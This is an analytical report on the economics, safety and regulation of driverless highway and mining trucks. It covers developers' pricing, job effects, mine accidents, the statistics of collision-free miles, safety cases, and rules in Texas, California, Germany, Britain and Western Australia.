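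Insurance could raise or lower the total. Premiums averaged 10.6 cents a mile in 2025, so halving them would save about 5 cents, as much as going from ten trucks per operator to forty. But crashes also cost carriers money outside premiums. In fleets of more than 1,000 trucks, ATRI found that premiums averaged 7.6 cents a mile, deductibles and self-insurance another 5.4 cents, and litigation 3.6 cents. It explains that plaintiffs demand more from large fleets because those fleets have more money. Plaintiffs could also demand more from a driverless fleet backed by a well-funded technology company, so its costs might not fall in proportion to its crashes. Premiums for conventional trucks have kept rising even though crash rates have fallen since 2019.

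### What developers charge

Aurora has two business models. Under the current one, *transportation as a service*, it holds the operating permits, controls the trucks, pays for insurance and charges for moving the freight. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports a revenue target of more than $2 a mile. Under the other, *driver as a service*, the customer buys and runs the trucks and subscribes to the driving system and related services. Aurora plans to start moving customers to this model in 2027. Hirschbach Motor Lines intends to add 500 of these trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028.

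Reports in 2025 put the price of driver as a service at 65 to 85 cents a mile, and Aurora now aims for the top of that range or above. MarketBeat reports that Aurora's finance chief, David Maday, compared an indicative price of 85 cents with about $1 for a human driver. Compared with ATRI's latest figure for a human driver, the customer would save about 18 cents a mile, or nearly 8% of the total cost, before paying for field crews and extra inspections. Aurora also claims 15 cents of indirect savings and up to 30% better fuel efficiency, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) 47th Annual Raymond James Institutional Investor Conference summary*. A truck that went 30% further on each gallon would save about 11 cents a mile, but if some of that saving comes from driving more slowly, a carrier could get that part with human drivers too.

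Charging by the mile also affects who benefits when trucks run longer hours. A customer who doubles a truck's mileage spreads the cost of the truck over more miles but still pays Aurora 85 cents for each mile of automated driving. Aurora's cost per mile also falls, and it keeps that saving unless competition forces it to lower its price.

Banks are more optimistic than ATRI's figures justify. Bank of America, quoted by CNBC, compares Aurora's 85 cents a mile with about $1.30 for a human driver's wages and benefits, but ATRI's average for those is 27 cents lower. Ravi Shanker of Morgan Stanley estimates that an autonomous fleet should be nearly 7.5 times as profitable as a human-driven one. The multiple is so large because trucking margins are thin. If a carrier earns 3 cents a mile, saving 20 cents multiplies its profit by more than seven. It could keep that profit only until enough rivals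 had the same trucks and began to cut their rates.

Kodiak also licenses its driving system to customers who own their trucks. NewsBreak's transcript of Kodiak's third-quarter earnings call describes an agreement with DTL Transport for 75 trucks on public highways, which Kodiak believes is the first binding contract of its kind for long-haul work. Kodiak aims for 5,000 trucks and more than $1 billion in annual revenue in 2029. If nearly all of that revenue came from the trucks, each would bring in about $200,000 a year, more than twice the current average cost of a driver per truck.

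Aurora's targets also imply heavy use of each truck. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* reports that Aurora expects 30,000 trucks and more than $5 billion in revenue in 2030, or about $167,000 a truck. At 85 cents a mile, each truck would have to drive about 196,000 miles a year to earn that. At today's average mileage, the same fleet would bring in only about $2.2 billion. Both companies are therefore counting on customers to use driverless trucks at least twice as much as ordinary ones.

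### What developers earn

Developers currently earn far less than they spend. Aurora lost $816 million in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. In the third quarter of 2026, it lost $234 million on revenue of $3 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). Kodiak also had revenue of $3 million that quarter, and an operating loss of $50.4 million.

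These losses are a poor guide to the cost of running one more truck, because most of the money presumably goes on development. But the price of 85 cents doesn't prove that a developer can supply the service for less. Maday expects Aurora's gross margin, which leaves out development and overheads, to turn positive as its fleet grows from about 200 trucks in late 2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2027. Until then, by its own forecast, Aurora will lose money on the freight it moves. Cheaper equipment should help. Aurora says its second-generation hardware costs less than half as much as the first, and Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* reports that production of a third generation should start in the second half of 2027.

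Maday also expects positive cash flow in 2028 "on a run-rate basis", meaning that Aurora would take in more cash than it spends if one good period's results continued for a year. Aurora's operations used $225 million in the second quarter of 2026, or $900 million a year at that rate. If Aurora earned its long-term target margin of 60% on 85 cents a mile, it would have 51 cents a mile to cover this. It would then need almost 1.8 billion miles a year, or about 7,800 trucks at 225,000 miles each. To meet the 2028 target, Aurora would have to multiply its fleet nearly eightfold within a year, cut its spending sharply, or earn much more per mile. Kodiak spends less and aims to break even later, in 2029.

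### What mines have measured

Mines have less to gain from longer hours because they already ran their trucks day and night, with drivers working in shifts. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, and that loading and hauling costs were about 15% lower per unit. The extra time is nearly two hours a day, roughly what meal breaks and two shift changes might take.

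Fortescue has claimed a larger productivity gain, about 30%. Productivity can mean tonnes per hour, per truck or per worker, so the two companies' figures are hard to compare. Both companies measured their own fleets and had an interest in good results. A mine that converts a pit to driverless trucks also improves its roads, traffic rules and radio network, and the driverless trucks may be newer than the ones they are compared with. Some of the gain may therefore come from changes that would also have helped human drivers.

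Even so, these figures come from large operating fleets, whereas most of the highway figures are targets. The fleet figures support the claim that driverless haulage can lower costs on a well-run closed site, but not that it can double utilisation on highways, where the starting point, the roads and the supply of work are all different.

The labour saving per truck is probably larger in a mine. A truck that works day and night needs about four drivers if they work 12-hour shifts on a rota like that of Aurora's remote specialists. At Rio Tinto's ratio of 25 trucks to a controller, four controllers on the same rota can cover 25 trucks, which would otherwise need about 100 drivers. Employing patrollers and technicians to look after the trucks and the map reduces this saving.

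### Drivers' jobs

Driverless trucks have not yet had a visible effect on the number of American truck drivers. ATRI uses federal data on production workers in long-distance trucking as a rough count of drivers. In the first half of 2026, that count was below its 2024 level and well below where it was before the pandemic, despite some recent growth. Weak demand for freight is a much better explanation for the fall, which is too large for a few dozen driverless trucks to have caused.

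The same data weaken the argument that driverless trucks only take jobs that carriers cannot fill. CNBC refers to a driver shortage, but ATRI describes a soft labour market in which carriers have less need to compete for drivers. Drivers' wages rose by 2.5% in 2025, slightly less than prices. Some carriers may struggle to fill particular jobs, such as those that keep people away from home for weeks, even if there is no overall shortage. FleetOwner reports that several large carriers are preparing to raise pay.

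The effect would be much larger if Aurora met its 2030 target of 30,000 trucks. At 225,000 miles a year each, they would do the work of about 78,000 average trucks, most of which have one driver. At 50 miles an hour, about half of the 30,000 would be moving at any moment. If every ten moving trucks needed one remote operator and one field worker, and each post took four employees to fill around the clock, the fleet would need about 12,000 people. On these assumptions, and with no growth in freight, about 66,000 driving jobs would be lost without new jobs to replace them. That is a small share of the drivers needed for the 3.5 million heavy trucks that CNBC reports, citing the Department of Transportation, but the losses would fall mainly on long-distance drivers along a few busy routes.

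Lower prices could increase the amount of freight, and drivers could move to local work at either end of the driverless routes. But the drivers who lose work may not be the ones who get the new jobs. Aurora's remote specialists, some of them former vehicle operators, work in Coppell and Pittsburgh, too far for a driver in El Paso to commute. Field work along the routes would be closer to home, but it requires a mechanic's skills more than a driver's.

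In 2018 Suncor, a Canadian company that mines oil sands, said that introducing about 150 driverless haul trucks would eliminate about 400 heavy-equipment jobs over six years, after counting the new positions. This was the company's forecast, not a count of actual job losses, and an employer can make such cuts partly through retirement and retraining. But it suggests that new jobs supervising driverless trucks replace only some of the old jobs driving them.

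## Which risks disappear with the safety driver, and which appear?

Taking the safety driver out of the truck keeps that person out of danger but removes a safeguard for everyone nearby. Whether driverless trucks are safer overall than ordinary ones depends mostly on how well their automated systems drive. Driverless highway trucks have not yet covered enough miles to show whether they are safer.

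### Risks that disappear

Taking the driver out of a haul truck removes the person most likely to die if it crashes or goes over an edge, whether or not automation prevents such accidents. *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025), from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), records the death of an American miner that day, when his haul truck went over the bank of earth beside a haul road and into a flooded pit. MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026) reports another driver's death, in a collision between two haul trucks on 6 July 2026. When a driverless truck went over an edge at the Chilean copper mine Centinela in November 2026, its cab was empty and nobody was injured.

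Fatigue and distraction at the wheel disappear too. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, collected 53 major truck crashes in North America. They attributed 31 mainly to the truck driver and 13 to other road users. The driver-related causes included fatigue, inattention, speeding and misjudging icy roads. They chose the crashes from official investigations and news reports, so the proportions may not hold for truck crashes in general.

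These 31 crashes are an argument for automation, but not for removing the safety driver from a truck that already drives itself, where the tired person is a supervisor. Removing the supervisor prevents only the crashes that a bad intervention would cause, for example when a startled safety driver brakes so hard that the car behind hits the trailer. Useful interventions are presumably more common than harmful ones, or developers would have little reason to put safety drivers in their test trucks. So an automated truck is probably a little more dangerous to other people without its safety driver. The safety argument for an empty cab has to be that the truck is still safer than one driven by a human.

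Lu and colleagues propose a compromise in which a person drives the first truck of a convoy and automated trucks follow. This keeps someone who can exercise judgement near every truck, but the operator must still pay the lead driver.

Removing the safety driver can move takeover errors to the operations centre rather than eliminate them. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed four more crash reports with the federal road safety regulator, including one classed as a remote operator collision. One report isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that the risk is real for companies whose operators can drive vehicles remotely.

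### Risks at the roadside

A safety driver can correct a mistake that the system has not detected. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in Australia in May 2019, an excavator moved into the path of a bulldozer that was reversing in semi-autonomous mode. The bulldozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways. According to the NSW Resources Regulator, the bulldozer stopped after five seconds, when its system detected that the tracks were slipping. Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* reports that rescuers had to free the excavator's driver, who was unhurt. Someone in the bulldozer might not have prevented the collision but would probably have felt it at once.

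An automated response can also make a crash worse. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 was pulling over, normally a cautious response. Stefan Heck, chief executive of the vehicle safety company Nauto, explains in Heavy Duty Trucking's *The Biggest Gap in Driverless Trucking Isn't Tech. It's Safety Validation* (2026) that Cruise had programmed it to do this in situations it could not handle. A human driver would have been much more likely to realise that somebody was underneath.

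Without a safety driver, there is nobody aboard to hear or feel a mechanical fault, and FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions* describes further faults specific to automated trucks. Grime and insects can gradually degrade a laser sensor, with nobody there to notice the picture getting worse. A backup brake can fail unnoticed because the truck doesn't use it until the main one fails, so technicians have to test it regularly.

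FreightWaves gives no figures for how many crashes drivers prevent by noticing faults. Mechanical failures contributed to less than 10% of the crashes in the collection from Lu and colleagues, but all of those trucks had drivers. In one case, a wheel came off a dump truck in British Columbia and hit an oncoming car. A proper inspection before departure would have prevented the crash. Careful inspections may therefore catch many of the faults a driver would notice on the road.

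When a fault stops a driverless truck, nobody is on board to deal with it. FreightWaves describes a hypothetical truck with a failed tyre on a dark interstate shoulder at 2 am, 45 minutes from the nearest support vehicle. In an ordinary truck, the driver would have to stand beside traffic to set out warning triangles. A driverless truck avoids that danger, and cab-mounted beacons can warn motorists immediately, but the recovery crew faces the same traffic later.

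A truck that breaks down without a driver may also stay where it stopped for longer. If a driver could fix a fault in ten minutes and a field crew needs an hour, including travel, passing motorists are exposed to the stationary truck for six times as long. The difference is much smaller when the fault needs a mechanic anyway.

After a collision, a trucker can check on the people in the other vehicle, fetch a fire extinguisher and call for help. A remote operator can make the call and give the truck's exact position, but physical help has to come from passers-by or emergency crews. If the crash also destroys the truck's antennas, staff at the operations centre may know only that the truck has stopped transmitting.

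### Faults and attacks that affect many trucks

A software fault can endanger every truck in the fleet. Suppose the software mishandles a situation that a truck meets once in 10 million miles. If each truck drives 225,000 miles a year, the figure Aurora claims for its trucks, a fleet of 30 would meet that situation about once every 18 months, and a fleet of 30,000 about every 13 hours. A company can therefore run a small fleet for a long time without discovering a fault that would cause frequent crashes in a large one.

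Heck describes how floodwater washed a Waymo robotaxi into a creek in May 2026 because the company had not programmed it to avoid flooded roads. Other cars with the same software would have had the same gap. But a company can correct such a fault across the fleet with one update, much faster than it could retrain thousands of drivers. Each update can also introduce new faults. Aurora has made four major software releases since April 2025, according to FreightWaves.

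An attack on the remote link could also affect many trucks. Jamming the signal could strand them. An intruder could do more harm by sending false advice or by driving a truck that allows remote driving. A forged software update would probably be the most dangerous attack, because it could disable the onboard checks.

An intruder in a mine's central software could give trucks permission to enter the same stretch of road at the same time, although each truck would still have its own obstacle detection.

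A safety driver protects against all of these attacks to some extent, because a person in the cab can usually brake without the network. With nobody aboard, the operations centre may have to send its stop command over the link that the attacker controls. Mines can reduce this weakness with a separate stop signal, such as the one sent by Caterpillar's hand-held transmitters. Companies publish little about their defences, which is reasonable because the details could help an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot judge how large the risk is.

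### What went wrong in mines

The best-documented accidents come from mines, partly because Australian regulators publish their findings. In one, a driverless truck collided with a water cart at an intersection that had no markings on the ground. According to WorkSafe WA, the controller had directed the truck, during a night shift, to turn right at the intersection and loop into position under an excavator's bucket. The truck detected the oncoming water cart but, at about 40 kilometres an hour, could not avoid it. The cart's driver tried to get out of the way and suffered minor injuries.

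The cart's driver had a display for monitoring the truck's path but was not fully aware of that path at the time. WorkSafe WA blamed an inadequate process for planning and assigning roads in the control system. So the supervisors made their mistake before the truck set off, by opening a road to the trucks without telling the people who shared it.

A near miss in the same state came from a misunderstanding about why trucks had stopped. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, describes how two driverless trucks stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection, and the mine sent two workers to board them and drive them away. The trucks were still connected, but other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, so the system had stopped the trucks to keep them clear of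 a virtual safety bubble.

Staff then deactivated those other vehicles in the system. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous task, just as the workers were about to climb aboard. Two horn blasts warned them. One worker got into the cab and took control, while the other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

The trucks were in "exception mode", from which they could restart on their own, not the suspended mode that makes them safe to approach. The workers did not look at the lights on the trucks that showed the mode. DMIRS thought earlier communication problems might have made people less wary. It also criticised the fact that staff could override a critical safety function, and noted that the trucks had not detected a person about to board.

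DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also asked mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control. Doing so keeps the recovery crew away from the truck, which is a reason for remote driving that has little to do with traffic.

A similar sequence ended in a collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, probably in August 2023. Mining Monthly reports that when communications failed, an excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back to the cab. A driverless truck then began reversing towards the excavator and hit it before the operator could move the boom.

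In both cases, the danger came when the trucks started again. A safe response to a lost connection includes both stopping the truck and making sure nobody is nearby when the connection returns. Caterpillar's A-Stop is designed for this, because a truck stays stopped until the person who pressed the button clears it. A crew approaching a truck on a highway shoulder needs an equally reliable way to keep it from moving.

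Supervisors can also miss a change in the weather. In March 2019 two driverless trucks lost traction on a haul road at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine and collided at 14 and 27 kilometres an hour. BHP blamed heavy rain, but somebody still has to slow the trucks down or take them off the road when it falls. DMIRS told the Australian trade publication Fully Loaded that control-room operators must make sound decisions and that verifying local conditions is critical.

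### Crashes in 2025 and 2026

Two accidents at BHP's Escondida mine in Chile are harder to assess because the workers' union and the company disagree about the dates. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, 2025) reports the union's claim that a driverless truck hit a shovel on 25 August and that another had overturned the week before. BHP said one of the accidents had happened in March. It was still investigating the collision with the shovel, which it said involved "no exposed people".

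Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The union has often criticised BHP and has gone on strike during contract negotiations. BHP had announced only a month earlier that its driverless fleet was complete. The company said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material moves in the pit. Patricio Tapia, the head of the union, replied that people still do other work in the area, such as maintaining roads.

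The accident at Centinela may prove more important. Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta* reports that on the morning of 12 November 2026 the truck lost its connection to the control system and then went over the edge. Chile's mining regulator confirmed the accident, and the company closed off the area and began an inquiry (Bejarano, 2026, *Camión autónomo se desbarranca en Minera Centinela tras perder comunicación durante operación*). Investigators have not established whether the lost connection caused the accident. If it did, the truck failed to stop safely on its own, which was the most basic thing it had to do without help.

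### NHTSA's warning about emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. According to NHTSA (2026), vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". He told developers to put resources into fixing the problem immediately and said the agency would arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that the agency has begun drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

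The letter does not name any company or mention trucks, so it is not evidence that driverless trucks have obstructed emergency crews. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interprets it as aimed at Waymo, which had driverless operations in 11 American cities. Highway trucks also spend less time near burning buildings. But a highway crash is also an emergency scene, often with flares, cones and fire engines in the traffic lanes, and a loaded truck that fails to identify it correctly needs more distance to stop than a car.

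Some work to prepare emergency crews has begun. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute has developed one guide to recognising automated vehicles and another to dealing with them. FreightWaves reports that Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association launched a course in late 2025 on how to approach a driverless vehicle, shut it down and talk to its operations centre. Such training helps crews with a stopped vehicle, but is much less useful when the vehicle is still driving towards them.

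### How much do 440,000 miles prove?

Aurora says its trucks drove nearly 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with no collision attributed to the Aurora Driver. In CBS News' *When will driverless 18-wheelers hit North Texas highways?*, John Nohinek, a lawyer who represents people injured in truck crashes, answers that American truckers together drive more than 190 billion miles a year. At that rate, they cover 440,000 miles in about 73 seconds.

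Even a short record without collisions sets some limit on how dangerous the trucks can be. Suppose collisions happen independently of each other, at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is:

P(none) = e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a collision, its true collision rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

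The upper limit for 440,000 miles is about 6.8 collisions per million miles. At that rate, a truck driving the American average of 85,991 miles a year would have a collision attributed to its driving system about every 20 months. The real rate may be far lower, but Aurora's record cannot yet rule out a rate this high.

The record provides even less information about fatal crashes. American trucks are in roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, though the rate varies somewhat from year to year. At that rate, human drivers would also cover 440,000 miles without a fatal crash more than 99% of the time.

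To show with 95% confidence that driverless trucks have a lower rate than the assumed human rate of 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive 200 million miles (3 ÷ 1.5 × 100 million) without a fatal crash. If the human rate is actually 1.3, the requirement rises to about 230 million miles, and if it is 1.8, it falls to about 167 million. One fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement from 200 million miles to about 316 million.

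The table shows how long this would take if every truck drove the 225,000 miles a year that Aurora claims.

| Driverless trucks | Time to drive 200 million miles |
|---|---|
| 30, Aurora's fleet in October 2026 | 30 years |
| 200, its target for the end of 2026 | 4.4 years |
| 1,000, its forecast for the end of 2027 | 11 months |
| 30,000, its target for 2030 | 11 days |

Aurora therefore has to decide whether to expand long before it has this evidence. If its trucks were as dangerous as human-driven ones, it could expect three fatal crashes in those 200 million miles.

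The calculation also assumes that all the miles are alike. Aurora has changed its software several times and introduced new hardware in July 2026, and bad weather often kept its trucks off the road in 2025. Miles that older trucks drove in good weather are only partial evidence of how safely newer trucks will drive in rain.

The miles are also poor evidence about roadside risks, because an observer rode in Aurora's driverless trucks until July 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

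Financial Express reports 500,000 miles for early October. If there was still no attributed collision by then, the limit falls to about 6 per million miles.

### What "attributed" leaves out

A company can report no *attributed* collisions, however many it has had, if it blames them all on somebody or something else. Some of that blame is fair, because no driving system can prevent a careless motorist from running into the back of a trailer. But if the truck braked for a shadow, that error contributed to the crash, even if the police blamed the motorist for following too closely.

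In February 2019 a driverless truck belonging to the mining company Fortescue ran into another that was parked. In *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*, Burton quotes Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, as saying the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". She may have been right, since a wrong map or a controller's mistake could explain it. But Fortescue was still investigating when she said so, and a count of collisions attributed to the autonomous system would have left this one out.

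Aurora's measure could miss many of the risks that appear when the safety driver leaves. Suppose a truck pulls over correctly after a tyre fails, waits 45 minutes for a crew, and is hit by a drowsy motorist. The driving system did nothing wrong, but the crash might not have happened if somebody aboard had been able to deal with the fault sooner.

Counting every collision avoids arguments about blame, but the totals are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven and a comparable figure for human drivers. FreightWaves reports, for example, that Waymo disclosed 1,429 incidents to NHTSA between July 2021 and November 2025, with 117 injuries and two deaths. Gatik, another driverless truck company, has completed 60,000 driverless orders without incident, but this count is also hard to interpret because an order can involve a trip of any length. The most useful record would list every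 collision and every long stop, with the miles driven and a short account of each event, so that outsiders could judge the cause.

### Simulation and near misses

Simulation can make up for some of the missing miles. Developers can rebuild a real event and run it again with a wetter road or a smaller gap between vehicles. They can also replay a safety driver's intervention without the driver, to work out whether the truck would have crashed. This is especially useful for deciding whether to remove the safety driver, because it estimates which crashes the driver was preventing.

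Heck objects that "you can only simulate things that you've thought of", and he is right. If nobody at a company has thought about flooded roads, its simulations will not include them, and a billion simulated miles will not reveal the gap. But no developer could meet his proposed standard before launch. He wants data from hundreds of billions of miles, which by Nohinek's figure is more than American truckers drive in a year.

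Near misses are more common than crashes, so a small fleet can learn from them sooner. If a truck had to brake hard once every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), 440,000 miles would produce 44 events, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%. But hard braking is a good guide to crashes only if the two have similar causes. Inattentive people tend to have close calls before a serious crash, whereas an automated system might drive smoothly for years and then fail to recognise an overturned trailer.

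Detailed accounts of single near misses can be more useful than rates. The two workers in Western Australia escaped unhurt, but DMIRS found several causes that other mines could correct before a truck killed somebody. Developers of driverless highway trucks could publish similar accounts of close calls between their trucks and the crews who go out to them, because collision-free mileage does not measure that risk.

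## Who decides that the safety driver may leave, and on what evidence?

The developer of a driverless truck usually decides when the safety driver may leave, using evidence it has mostly gathered itself. Truck makers, customers and governments can each delay the decision, though governments' power varies considerably from place to place.

### How a safety case works

Developers organise their evidence in a safety case. Aurora published its safety case framework in 2021 and designed it to cover trucks with and without a person at the wheel. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five narrower claims support it: the vehicles drive safely when everything works, they stay safe when something fails, the company finds and corrects safety problems, the vehicles withstand foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

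Engineers divide each of these into smaller claims until they reach one that they can test. Under the claim about failures, for instance, one smaller claim might be that a truck whose main steering motor fails at 65 miles an hour can still reach the shoulder. The evidence could include the specification of the backup motor, a test plan and the test results. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* calls this product evidence. Successful steering tests show little if the engineers chose only easy ones. Aurora also wants process evidence, such as an internal audit, to show that its staff produced the results systematically and that someone suitably independent reviewed them.

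Each team links its evidence to a claim, and Aurora then assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. According to Aurora, staff report every quarter to a Safety Review Board on the state of the safety cases, including the cases' assumptions, limitations and unresolved findings. Aurora "closes" a case when it judges that the whole argument holds. Aurora's *Guiding the Industry* describes closing the case as the basis for the company's "Go" decision in 2025. Aurora has also used the framework to validate night driving and new routes, and it closed a case for its new trucks and hardware before launching them in July 2026.

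"Acceptably" is the difficult word in the top claim. Engineers can measure how often a backup motor works, but someone has to decide how often is enough, and Aurora makes that decision for its own vehicles.

Kodiak reported that its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks was 93% complete in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). An incomplete safety case does not yet support its top claim, and the percentage is hard to interpret because the remaining 7% could be paperwork or the most difficult tests. Stefan Heck of Nauto told Heavy Duty Trucking that the last 3% of autonomous driving is a thousand times harder than the first 50%, though his numbers are rhetorical.

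Edge Case, a Pittsburgh company that assesses the safety of automated systems, reviewed Aurora's safety case for three months and found it well structured, in line with the industry's best practices and actively maintained. In its announcement, Edge Case calls the assessment independent but also says that it "partnered with" Aurora. These findings concern the argument's quality and upkeep. They do not show that the trucks are safe, because a well-structured argument can still rest on too few tests.

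Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks for Daimler Truck, gives its assessor more power. Although Torc still hires the assessor, it will not remove the driver until that third party has endorsed the safety case, including the evidence for each claim.

### The observer in Aurora's PACCAR trucks

In May 2025, PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat. Aurora had already made its "Go" decision, and its system had driven more than 6,000 miles between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident nobody needed to be in the seat but would respect the request of a long-time partner. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) pointed out that he did not elaborate on the prototype parts that prompted the request.

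Aurora owned the trucks, so PACCAR probably could not order it to comply. But Aurora needed PACCAR's help to build driverless trucks in large numbers. PACCAR had good reasons for caution. Aurora's safety case depended partly on PACCAR's parts, whose weaknesses PACCAR knew best, and a serious crash would involve a truck with PACCAR's Peterbilt badge.

Aurora told Heavy Duty Trucking that the observer only monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns, and "could be in any seat", as Lockridge reported. If so, it is hard to see why PACCAR asked for the observer to move from the back to the front. The request makes more sense if PACCAR wanted somebody within reach of the controls in case one of its parts failed, which fits Insurance Journal's account that this person could intervene.

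Aurora eventually removed the observer by switching to a new truck. In February 2026 it planned to start running a new fleet without observers in the second quarter, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*. The fleet, which uses International tractors, started work on 22 July, about three weeks late. Roush, a manufacturing company, fits the tractors with backup systems and Aurora's equipment.

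Neither PACCAR nor Volvo had fully approved trips without an observer as of July 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley note reported by FreightWaves. The bank expected PACCAR to agree eventually and Volvo to do so when it begins its own driverless service in early 2027. A truck maker can therefore delay the observer's removal, but only until the developer finds another suitable truck.

Customers also have a say. Aurora said it would use the new trucks for customers that had approved driverless operations, including Hirschbach, Uber Freight and McLane. Investors, meanwhile, want the driver removed. Ravi Shanker of Morgan Stanley wrote that carriers, shippers and investors repeatedly said they were waiting for the empty cab as a milestone. That gives a developer a strong commercial reason to judge its own evidence generously.

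### Who permits an empty cab?

The table compares five sets of rules. Britain's are not yet fully in force, and California's heavy trucks are still at the stage of testing with safety drivers.

| Place | Who permits an empty cab | What the rules require of remote operators | Who answers for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The state authorises the company, largely on the company's own certification | No special qualification; the company must file a plan for emergency crews | Whoever a court finds at fault, or the maker of a defective product |
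| California | The state, in stages | Training and the right class of driving licence, once testing moves to empty vehicles | As in Texas; police send notices of traffic violations to the manufacturer |
| Germany | A federal authority approves the vehicle and the competent local authority approves where it runs | A technical supervisor who can approve manoeuvres and switch the system off | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault, through its insurer |
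| Great Britain | The government authorises the vehicle and licenses the operator | The licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the trip | The insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible |
| Western Australian mines | The mine operator, under workplace safety law | Training and competence for the job | The mine operator, alongside others with safety duties |

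The United States has no federal permit for running a truck with nobody in the cab. In 2018 the Department of Transportation interpreted its trucking rules as not assuming that a human driver is aboard, which left the main decision to the states.

A 2025 Texas law requires a company to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before it runs commercial vehicles without a human driver. The company certifies, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. Officials don't have to examine the safety case before granting authorisation, so their strongest power is to suspend or restrict it later if the vehicles endanger the public.

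California did not allow companies to test driverless technology in heavy trucks until 2026. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). By late September Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel.

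California's 2025 draft rules would have required a company to drive 500,000 test miles in heavy trucks at each stage before moving to the next. Ten trucks, each driving the 225,000 miles a year that Aurora claims for its own, could cover that distance in less than three months. The distance is long enough to expose common faults but far too short to measure the risk of a fatal crash.

Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, a national framework that would require companies to write a safety case. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small-business truckers, supports a national standard but opposes this one. Its president, Todd Spencer, objects in Land Line's *OOIDA on driverless truck exemption* that the government would not have to verify the safety cases, and that companies might never have to hand them over. Land Line is OOIDA's own magazine,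 so it is reliable on the association's position but not neutral on the bill. The objection is still serious, because if nobody outside the company has to read a safety case, its quality depends entirely on the company's willingness to find fault with itself.

Germany requires more before a trip begins. Since 2021 its law has required one approval for the vehicle and another for the area in which it operates. The federal motor transport authority granted the permit for Einride's cabless truck, but an approved truck still cannot operate on roads that are found unsuitable. This system suits a service that shuttles between a warehouse and a shop, but a carrier that wanted to use hundreds of routes would need many more approvals.

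Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets separate requirements for the vehicle and its operator. The company behind the driving system must show that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and a trip with nobody responsible aboard also needs a licensed operator. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

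In Western Australia, the mine operator decides when haul trucks can run without drivers. The 2015 code of practice described earlier sets out what a competent operator should consider. It is not a licence, but a court can use it to judge whether an operator did enough. The international standard ISO 17757 adds safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in mining and earthmoving. Leaving the decision to the operator is easier to defend in a mine than on a highway, because the operator controls the roads as well as the trucks, and the people most at risk are workers to whom it already owes legal duties.

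### What remote operators must be able to do

Germany's *technical supervisor* must be able to assess a request, approve a manoeuvre and deactivate the driving system, but does not have to watch each vehicle all the time. In its detailed requirements of 2022, Germany demanded an engineering degree or comparable technical qualification. Aurora, by contrast, requires an ordinary driving licence and a clean record, then trains its specialists itself.

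Engineers may not do this job better. They may understand why a sensor has failed, but reading a road worker's gestures takes experience of roads. Requiring an engineering degree also makes supervisors expensive and scarce. Testing candidates on the task itself, such as spotting a crouching worker on the screen, would probably protect people more.

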